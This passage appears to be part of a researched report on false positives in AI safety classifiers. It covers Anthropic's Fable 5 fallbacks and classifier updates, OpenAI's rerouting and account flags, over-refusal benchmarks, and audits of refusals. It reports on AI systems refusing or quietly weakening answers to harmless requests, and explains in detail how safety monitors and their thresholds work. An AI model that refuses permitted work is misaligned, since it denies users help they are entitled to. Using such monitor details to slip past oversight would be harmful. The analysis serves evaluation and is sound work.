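Each remaining false positive does more damage, however, because the user can't see it. A programmer who sees a fallback can rephrase the question, complain or use another assistant. A student who asks how to train a small language model across several computers, and gets a deliberately weakened answer, may think it's the best the model can do. Users can't report mistakes they don't notice, so the owner loses complaints that would help it count its errors. The "very few false positives" were Anthropic's own estimate, which users had no way to check.

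Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would still downgrade some of these requests after the change, partly because its terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category entirely, which is a disagreement about policy that even a perfectly accurate classifier would not settle.

### Fallbacks in independent tests

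People who evaluate AI models ran into the visible classifiers too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports these results from before the model's temporary withdrawal in June:

| Test | Share of items that Fable 5 refused or handed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with expert questions from many subjects | 9% of questions |
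| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity | Nearly 100% |

The rates are higher than Anthropic's 5% of sessions, probably because these tests contain much more science than ordinary traffic. Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions.

Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The gap comes from flagged questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the classifiers must have stopped at least 37.6% of the questions. Nearly all of these were false positives by most people's standards, because an exam question whose answer the examiners already know offers little to a malicious user, though most of the biology and chemistry questions among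 them were not false positives under Anthropic's launch policy. Flagged questions were evidently rare on Vals AI's overall index, where the stricter scoring lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Even professional testers had trouble telling which model had answered. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, and evaluators had to search the logs for it.

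### The safety margin and the July classifier

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic had trained after Amazon researchers reported a gap in the existing safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

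According to the same announcement, Anthropic's classifiers block both clearly harmful cybersecurity requests and ambiguous ones, such as requests to find security vulnerabilities, which could come from a defender or an attacker. They also block requests that fall in a safety margin next to these, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Better estimates of harm would affect these groups differently. If a defender and an attacker send the same words, no classifier that sees only the words can separate them, and the owner has to choose one policy for both. The margin exists largely because the classifier sometimes makes mistakes that a better one would avoid. In the normal model with s at 0.25, lowering the threshold from 0.42 to 0.32 cuts the share of harmful requests missed from 1% to 0.3%, but raises the false positive rate from 4.7% to 10%. With s at 0.2, the owner could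 miss the same 0.3% of harmful requests while blocking only about 1% of harmless ones.

Anthropic also intends the margin to protect against people who deliberately look for the classifier's errors. Someone who gets a request slightly past the classifier usually reaches only material inside the margin, which is very unlikely to be dangerous. An owner might want to keep this protection even if the classifier made almost no mistakes on ordinary traffic.

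### What the August update changed

Anthropic had been most restrictive about biology. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users and that the block was broader than it wanted in the long run. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and Anthropic wanted people to be able to use the model for other things in the meantime. Some of the caution at launch therefore came from the classifier being unfinished.

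On 7 August Anthropic announced a replacement classifier. Its staff had rewritten the rules in the classifier's constitution, described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could get Fable 5's help with lab results and symptoms, and clinicians could use it for more of their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5.

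Anthropic presented the update as a large reduction in false positives, but the update changed both the rules and the classifier. The new rules allow many requests that the launch policy blocked on purpose, and the retrained classifier may also apply its rules more accurately. Suppose 1,000 biology requests fell back before the update, 100 of which were harmful or dual-use, and 150 still fall back afterwards, including all 100 of those.

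| Standard of judgement | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rules: only harmful and dual-use biology should fall back | 10% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Launch policy: all 1,000 requests should fall back | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% |

Precision has improved greatly when measured against the new rules, but when measured against the launch policy, it was perfect all along and the new classifier misses most of what it should catch. Fallbacks fell by 85% in both rows, so we can't tell from that figure how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier. Testing the old and new classifiers against the same rules would separate the effect of the classifier from the effect of the rule change.

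Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. If it misses few such requests, the 85% figure supports the narrower conclusion that roughly 85% or more of the biology fallbacks under the launch settings involved requests Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later.

### Changes from September to December

Anthropic updated the model on 1 September. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, because the new model was more capable, but it also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because the card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose as part of the margin. In its August announcement, Anthropic had used the term for very low-risk requests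 inside the margin.

Whether false positives rise or fall can depend on the definition. Suppose one version of a classifier blocks 30 harmless requests by accident and 70 in its margin, and the next version blocks 10 by accident and 120 in its margin. False positives fall by two thirds under the September definition, which counts only the accidental blocks, and rise by 30% under the August definition, which counts both kinds. A user whose harmless request falls back has the same experience whether the block was accidental or in the margin.

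A policy change may again account for part of the improvement in Fable 5.1. All users can now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic had earlier given this as an example of an ambiguous request that its classifiers block. The model's safeguards were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5.

Anthropic's billing gives indirect evidence of where false positives remain. In June, Anthropic stopped charging API customers for requests that a safeguard refused before the model produced any output. On 24 September, it began charging again in three categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives" (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026): biology, the development of advanced language models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Cybersecurity is not on the list, so those refusals remain free, which suggests that Anthropic still saw a substantial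 number of mistakes there.

A classifier can produce few false positives and still have poor precision. If it refuses only ten requests a day but seven of them are harmless, most of its refusals are wrong. The count also depends on the policy, because refusing a toxicologist's legitimate question isn't a false positive if the policy blocks toxicology. Customers now pay for the requests that are still wrongly refused in these categories, even though they get no answer.

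During the dispute in June, Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard for language-model development would take time to get right. After about three months of visible operation, it reported few false positives in that category. But if the category still covered only about 0.03% of traffic, it could hardly have produced many.

In October, Anthropic described a way to find errors that its other classifiers make. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation right after it replies. It states whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm involved, and the priority for human review, and gives a one-sentence reason. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate.

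That rate would be far too high for refusing requests. If the stronger classifier flagged 0.1% of all conversations, it would flag only about 7% of those that self-assessment flagged. Self-assessment is better suited to choosing which conversations to review, where a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't affect the user. These figures also treat the stronger classifier's labels as correct, so they would not reveal errors that both methods make. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has helped them improve their other classifiers.

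The newest version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, as before. Organisations that need fewer restrictions can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded.

### OpenAI's rerouting and account flags

OpenAI has rerouted some suspicious requests to a less capable model since it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier first flags content related to cybersecurity, and OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 90% of that content. A reasoning model then classifies the content as harmful, high-risk dual-use or low-risk, and OpenAI reroutes some of the high-risk traffic.

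OpenAI published both recall and precision for the reasoning model. In the table, a flag is correct if the content was either harmful or high-risk dual-use.

| Text checked | Recall | Precision | Wrong flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 1.7 |
| The assistant's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | 3.1 |

The test was deliberately difficult. It included examples that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and cases on the border between high and low risk, all of which cybersecurity experts had labelled by hand. Precision on ordinary traffic could be higher, because most harmless requests are easier to recognise than those in the test, or lower, because harmful requests are rarer.

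Precision and recall limit the possible share of harmful or high-risk items in the test set. For responses, there were 2.8 times as many wrong flags as harmful or high-risk items, so those items made up at most 26% of the set. If they made up 10% of both responses and prompts, the false positive rate was 31% for responses and 15% for prompts. Neither rate would apply to a programmer asking how to stop a process.

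OpenAI acknowledges that it favoured recall over precision, and that its safeguards will sometimes prevent low-risk use as a result. It also lists limited precision among the remaining security risks. Too much caution at one stage can make the whole system less safe, because false positives give people and automated systems more cases to review, which can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

The company also adds up flags for each account. Depending on the risk, it may warn the user, restrict access to advanced cybersecurity functions or ban the account. According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.6, a later model, many recent flags can lead to extra checks on every request from an account, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. The checks are temporary, but new flags can extend them. While a check is running, users may be able to retry the request with a faster, less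 capable model. OpenAI says a warning does not by itself mean it has found a violation. Users can mark a block as a mistake, but this does not immediately lift the checks on their account.

Adding up flags averages out random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of an ordinary programmer's requests and 10% of a network security researcher's. Each makes 200 requests a week, errors are independent within each person's work, and ten flags in a week lead to extra checks. The programmer averages two false flags a week and will almost never reach ten, while the researcher averages 20 and will reach ten in more than 99% of weeks. The extra checks then slow down the researcher's unrelated requests too.

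OpenAI's remedy for such users is a programme that verifies their identity. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone repairing software or someone preparing to break into it. Knowing who sent the request helps distinguish the two. Suppose that 1% of the unverified people who send it are attackers, compared with 0.01% of the verified ones. If the system blocks requests that have more than a 0.1% chance of coming from an attacker, it should block the unverified users and allow the verified ones.

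The programme did not remove the problem at once. When it launched, OpenAI warned that developers and security professionals might be affected while the company calibrated its policies and classifiers. Verification also helps only people who can get it. OpenAI's biology programme is open to eligible researchers at approved organisations, which excludes a hobbyist whose harmless questions are flagged in the same way.

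### How benchmarks measure over-refusal

An over-refusal benchmark measures how often an assistant refuses prompts that sound harmful but are not. Researchers write or generate the prompts, confirm that they are harmless, send each one to the assistant and classify the replies. The measured refusal rate depends partly on whether researchers count partial refusals.

The best-known tests are now mainly of historical interest. XSTest, from 2023, uses handwritten questions. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 prompts, made by using language models to rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones. In Jordan's tests from August 2026, six recent models answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions but refused up to 45.2% of the prompts in the harder FalseReject set. Jordan used the same models for both sets, so the difference comes from the prompts.

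Developers run similar tests of their own. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. Science questions still triggered large numbers of fallbacks, which came from separate classifiers and concerned subjects outside these tests. The over-refusal results were therefore a poor guide to what biologists experienced in June.

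A model that over-refuses less can also be less safe. According to the September system card, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, on cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A change in the criterion c, the bar for refusing, would produce both patterns even if the models had become no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

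Safeguards outside the model make scoring harder. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, explains that a classifier refusal arrives as a technically successful response, so a developer who monitors only error messages will not notice it. If Opus 4.8 answers a flagged prompt as a fallback, a benchmark that checks only for an answer will also record no refusal.

According to the same guide, resending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal. If this is also true of harmless requests, most of these false positives behave like bias, because with random noise the second attempt would often succeed.

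### Why benchmark rates and live rates differ

A refusal rate on prompts that researchers chose for their difficulty can't stand in for a rate on live traffic. Suppose that 0.5% of the harmless requests an assistant receives sound harmful and the rest are ordinary, and that a benchmark contains only requests that sound harmful. Here are two invented assistants:

| | Refusals of ordinary requests | Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful | Live false positive rate | Benchmark result |
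|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.01% | 20% | 0.11% | 20% |
| Assistant B | 0.5% | 10% | 0.55% | 10% |

A looks twice as cautious as B on the benchmark, but B refuses five times as many harmless requests in live traffic. The live rate is more informative for an average user, and the benchmark for a security researcher, most of whose requests may sound harmful. The 0.05% of live traffic that Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged is not comparable with the 45.2% of FalseReject prompts that one model refused, because the two rates come from different kinds of requests.

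Test makers can widen the gap between error rates on tests and in ordinary use by choosing items that existing models got wrong. OpenAI built the disallowed-content tests in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card around cases in which its models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. These tests look for unsafe answers, not false refusals.

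This kind of selection also picks out random errors. Imagine an assistant that refuses each of 10,000 harmless prompts with an independent probability of 5%. Researchers run every prompt once and keep the 500 or so that it refused. By construction, its refusal rate on the new benchmark is 100%. If they run the benchmark again, the rate will be about 5%, although the assistant has not changed. Part of a newer model's apparent improvement on the benchmark can therefore be chance. If the original refusals came instead from a bias, such as a reaction to the word "kill", the assistant would refuse the same prompts again.

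Rates measured on live traffic can also be misleading, because users respond to refusals. If half of the biologists who used Fable 5 in June had switched to another assistant by July, the share of Fable 5's traffic that fell back would have dropped even if the classifier had not changed.

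## Telling estimation error from deliberate caution

A refusal rate doesn't show why a system refused a particular request. Suppose a parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the system refuses to answer. The refusal could have at least four causes.

| Cause | What happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The request usually scores 0.05, but this time it scored 0.15, above the threshold of 0.10. | New scores for the request average less than 0.10. |
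| Bias | The request scores about 0.15 every time because of the word "dangerous", although only 1% of such requests are harmful. | New scores stay above 0.10, but labelled examples show that they should be lower. |
| Low threshold | The score of 0.01 is accurate, but the owner has lowered the threshold to 0.005. | Labelled examples confirm the score, and a higher threshold releases the request. |
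| Rule | The owner's policy forbids all questions about toxic gases. | The written policy covers the request, and the refusal remains whatever the score. |

Noise and bias are errors in the estimate of harm, while thresholds and rules are normally the owner's decision.

A low threshold for refusing can be accidental. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* reports that adding an empty image to text requests shifted the threshold in 17 of 22 model settings, towards more refusals in 10 and fewer in 7. Presumably no developer intended this. An auditor therefore needs evidence that somebody chose a threshold before calling it deliberate.

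### Testing a refusal

A tester first has to find out which component refused. Jordan found that the provider's classifier caused 74% of Claude Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench's harder prompts. The model wrote the rest itself, so changing the classifier's threshold would not affect them.

Sending the same request again is the easiest test, but it detects only noise that changes between attempts. An assistant that picks its words at random may answer a request it refused the first time. A guard model usually gives identical text almost the same score, so its noise appears only when the tester rewords the request. For paraphrases of one sentence expressing agreement, Pinneri and Louizos measured a standard deviation of 0.08 in Llama Guard 3's scores.

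Averaging scores across several wordings separates noise from bias, as long as the wordings all keep whatever may be causing the bias. If half of them replace "dangerous" with "unwise", the average may fall because the word that raised the scores is gone, and the tester will mistake bias for noise. It is safer to score some wordings with "dangerous" and some without it, and compare the two averages.

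The tester should also leave out the score that led to the refusal, which is in the sample only because it was high. Suppose a request scored 0.25 and was refused, then scored 0.05 and 0.03 when it was reworded twice. The three scores average 0.11, which is above a threshold of 0.10, but the two new ones average 0.04.

Comparing two systems at equal recall shows whether one refuses more because its estimates are worse or because its bar for refusing is lower. Suppose system A refuses 8% of harmless requests and 95% of harmful ones, while system B refuses 3% and 85%. In the normal model, B would have to refuse about 10% of harmless requests to catch 95% of harmful ones. A therefore has the better estimates, and it refuses more harmless requests because its bar is lower. The result can change with the set of harmful requests, especially if attackers have adapted to one of the systems.

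Gupta and Tanwisuth used the same distinction to study how detailed instructions affect refusals. Their vaguest system prompts only named a priority, such as safety. The most detailed ones gave concrete conditions and a rule for doubtful cases, such as refusing by default. The average criterion c fell from 0.51 with the vaguest prompts to 0.36 with the most detailed, while d′ hardly changed. At a d′ of 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of harmless requests from 4.4% to 5.9% and refusals of harmful ones from 76% to 80%.

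An owner can also test a different threshold on recorded scores. Suppose raising it from 0.10 to 0.12 would release 400 harmless requests and two harmful ones. If the scores were accurate, about 11% of these requests, or 44, would be harmful, so the scores in this range are much too high. Keeping the threshold at 0.10 makes sense only if a miss is at least 200 times as bad as a wrong refusal. An owner who believes this might keep the threshold even after learning that the scores are too high.

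Finally, experts can relabel refused requests under the written policy. This separates refusals that the policy requires from those it doesn't, and can reveal mistakes in the original labels. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) describes such a review for a classifier that looks for self-harm in hospital notes. The researchers read the 30 most confident false positives at each site and 30 close to the threshold. Some of the confident ones described an overdose with suicidal intent but had been labelled negative in the reference data. Those near the threshold were more often the classifier's mistakes, such as flagging recreational drug use.

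Experts are less likely to overturn the labels in a carefully built dataset. *CourtGuard* (2026) examines how published moderation policies apply to the questions in XSTest, including one about killing a process. It attributes disagreements mainly to ambiguous questions and to judges that react to keywords or apply a hazard category too broadly, rather than to wrong labels.

### An invented audit of 1,000 refusals

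The numbers in this example are invented. An owner considers answering a harmful request nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, so it sets a guard model's threshold at 0.10. The owner's policy also forbids a few whole subjects. Auditors draw 1,000 refusals at random, and experts check each request against the policy. For each harmless request that the policy allows, the auditors then score 20 new wordings. They also group similar requests and use labelled examples, including requests the system answered, to estimate how many in each group are harmful.

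| Finding | Refusals | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful | 300 | Correct refusal |
| The request is harmless, but a written rule forbids it | 200 | Rule |
| The new scores average less than 0.10 | 60 | Noise |
| The new scores average 0.10 or more, but less than 10% of similar requests are harmful | 250 | Bias |
| The new scores average 0.10 or more, and at least 10% of similar requests are harmful | 190 | Low threshold |

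By this count, estimation error caused 310 of the 700 refusals of harmless requests, or 44%, and the owner's choices caused the other 390. Averaging scores would prevent most of the refusals due to noise, but the owner would have to correct the guard model to prevent those due to bias.

However, many refusals have more than one cause. Suppose raising the threshold to 0.50 would allow all 190 requests in the last row and 210 of the 310 that the auditors attributed to noise or bias. Each of those 210 refusals required both an inflated score and a low threshold. If the auditors had raised the threshold before checking the scores, they would have attributed 400 refusals to the low threshold and 100 to estimation error. The share attributed to error is 14% or 44%, depending on the order of the tests. Reporting the 210 separately would avoid this problem.

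The division is uncertain in two other ways. If the experts wrongly labelled 5% of the harmless requests as harmful, 35 refusals would be missing from the other rows, which is more than half the number attributed to noise. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 20 independent scores still has a standard error of about 0.03, so the auditors can't be confident about a request whose scores average 0.09 or 0.11.

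### Random answers and noisy scores

*The Instability of Safety*, first published in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, ran its repeated trials on Llama 3.1 8B and three other small open models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered the 876 harmful prompts with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers across the four models. Claude 3.5 Haiku classified each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help.

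An average of 7.8% of prompts received answers in more than one category at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1. Across all temperatures, the figure was 24.9%, but it fell to 11.4% when partial help counted as a refusal, so many of the changes were between refusing and partly helping.

A model's answers can vary even at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most probable word, because small rounding differences during computation can change a word and everything after it. The judge also adds noise. For Qwen 2.5, at least 9 of the 81 prompts whose labels changed at temperature 0 had five identical answers, so those changes came from the judge alone.

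For Llama, the study also compared single answers with the majority of repeated answers. With five answers at each temperature, the two agreed for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. With all 20 answers, they agreed 92.5% of the time. These figures slightly overestimate how often a new answer would match the majority, because each single answer was also counted in determining the majority.

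Instability was concentrated in certain subjects. The study called a prompt unstable if fewer than 80% of its answers fell into the same category. 89% of prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Prompts with words such as "bomb" or "kill" tended to get more consistent answers. If harmless requests with those words also get more consistent answers, asking again will seldom correct a wrong refusal.

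Randomness in an assistant's answers is different from noise in a harm score. An assistant with a stable 30% probability of refusing a request will refuse it about three times in ten, even though its assessment of the request never changes. A guard model may instead give a request the same wrong score every time, while its errors vary unpredictably between wordings. Averaging scores across wordings would help the guard model, but the assistant needs a rule for turning its probability into a decision.

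Setting the temperature to 0 makes the assistant always take the more probable decision, but this may not reduce wrong refusals by much. Imagine 1,000 harmless requests, of which 980 each have a 1% probability of refusal and 20 each have a 60% probability. If the assistant samples its decisions according to these probabilities, it refuses about 22 requests. At temperature 0 it refuses 20, and the same 20 users get a refusal every time they ask.

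Comparing a model's responses at different temperatures does not isolate the effect of noise, because temperature can affect more than randomness. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three language models on factual questions in 168,000 trials. Temperature affected both their sensitivity and their criterion, partly because it changed the models' answers as well as their confidence in them.

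Random changes go in both directions. *The Instability of Safety* used only harmful prompts, so it contains no direct evidence about refusals of harmless requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that repeating its tests at temperature 0 changed between 1.0% and 4.3% of refusal verdicts, and that the changes nearly cancelled out. In those tests, randomness changed which requests the models refused much more than how many they refused.

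### Evidence for bias

Jordan provides more direct evidence about harmless requests. In August 2026, Jordan took the prompts not labelled harmful that six production models had refused, and sent each one four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of these prompts received both refusals and other replies. The range rose to between 21.8% and 34.5% under the most permissive way of handling replies on which the two judges disagreed.

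Jordan concludes that a first refusal is usually stable. Jordan's measure leaves out prompts that a model refused at first and then answered all four times after that, so it underestimates the effect of chance. Stable refusals also don't prove bias, because a low threshold or a rule would produce them too.

The direction of a model's errors can also be stable. In Hu's tests, the models kept the same order, from those that flagged too much to those that missed too much, whichever one of the seven benchmarks was left out. The rates of false alarms and misses also hardly changed across three random seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.012. This is weaker evidence, because the models chose their most probable answer each time, so the seed could have little effect.

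Opposite biases can also cancel out in an overall figure. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes a method that searches for kinds of input on which a model's confidence is consistently too high or too low. Searches with different random seeds found much the same kinds of input, so the findings were not due to chance in the search.

The error may also arise after a model has assessed the request. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) argues that when models are asked harmless questions that sound harmful, they recognise suitable ways to answer but still lean towards words that begin a refusal. Better recognition of harm would not be enough to correct this.

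### Failures in low-resource languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, June 2026) found a similar gap between assessment and action. The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. For each model, the researchers averaged internal activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones in ten widely used languages, then took the difference between the averages as a direction. A prompt's harm score was its position along that direction.

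The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten widely used languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, such as Swahili and Khmer, which have little text online. The scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts well in most languages, but the scores of harmful prompts had shifted downwards, which is a bias towards too little caution.

Refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from about 1% to 9.8%, although a downward shift alone would have reduced them. On these averages, d′ fell from about 3.5 to 1.1. The models therefore separated harmful from harmless prompts much less well in their refusals, even though their activations still contained useful information about harm. Without Yoruba, an outlier, the models refused 6.5% of harmless prompts.

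Aziz and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the model's activations, using data that included 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. When the classifier labeled a prompt harmful, they strengthened the harm signal inside the model, and otherwise they removed it. In the low-resource languages, refusals rose to 67.2% for harmful prompts and 12.7% for harmless ones.

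The table shows how far harmless prompts were from the classifier's boundary, on a scale that differs between models. The last column covers harmful prompts that a model did not refuse.

| Model | Distance of newly refused harmless prompts | Distance of harmless prompts still answered | Unrefused harmful prompts that the classifier had judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.34 | 0.53 | 67.8% |
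| Gemma 2 9B | 0.35 | 1.12 | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 | 0.70 | 50.3% |

The newly refused harmless prompts were closer to the boundary in all three models, as expected if small errors pushed them across it. Either noise or bias could cause such errors, so the prompts' closeness to the boundary does not show which was responsible. The boundary also comes from the added classifier, not from the models' own refusals.

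The effect of the extra examples is clearer evidence of bias. For Llama, a classifier trained only on widely used languages produced a gap of 19 percentage points between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts. Adding the 64 examples from each low-resource language widened the gap to 41.5 points. If the errors were purely random, a correction learned from a few examples would not work on new prompts.

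But uncertainty near the boundary does not explain every failure. Of the harmful prompts that Qwen still didn't refuse, the classifier had correctly classified about two thirds. Moving the classifier's threshold would fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but few of Qwen's.

### Why developers may prefer caution

Even with unbiased scores, a developer may have reasons to make its assistant refuse many harmless requests. When an assistant helps someone cause harm, the developer may face bad publicity, a lawsuit or new regulation. A wrong refusal usually wastes a few minutes of the user's time, and the developer may never hear about it.

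Users and the developer therefore have different cutoffs under the cost rule. Suppose a wrong refusal is a loss of 1 unit for users but only 0.1 for the developer, and both count a miss as a loss of 100. The best cutoff is then about 1% for users and 0.1% for the developer. Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest designing system prompts so that the bar for refusing reflects how bad harmful help is relative to false refusals, but people can disagree about whose losses to include.

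But a low cutoff blocks few harmless requests when the estimates are good. If every harmless request scored 0 and every harmful one scored 1, cutoffs of 0.1% and 1% would lead to the same decisions. Smaller improvements in the scores would also help. In the earlier cost rule example, with 1% of requests harmful, lowering s from 0.25 to 0.2 removed almost three quarters of the wrong refusals without any change in the owner's priorities.

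This reply has limits. Better estimates change neither the owner's rules nor the ambiguity of a request that a defender and an attacker would word identically, as with Fable 5's safeguards. A developer may also use better estimates to catch more harm rather than to reduce false positives. If it keeps the false positive rate at 4.7% while s falls from 0.25 to 0.2, the share of harmful requests it misses falls from 1% to about 0.04%, but harmless users are flagged as often as before.

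Anthropic's 85% cut in biology fallbacks can't settle which of these happens in practice, because the company changed its rules and its classifier together.
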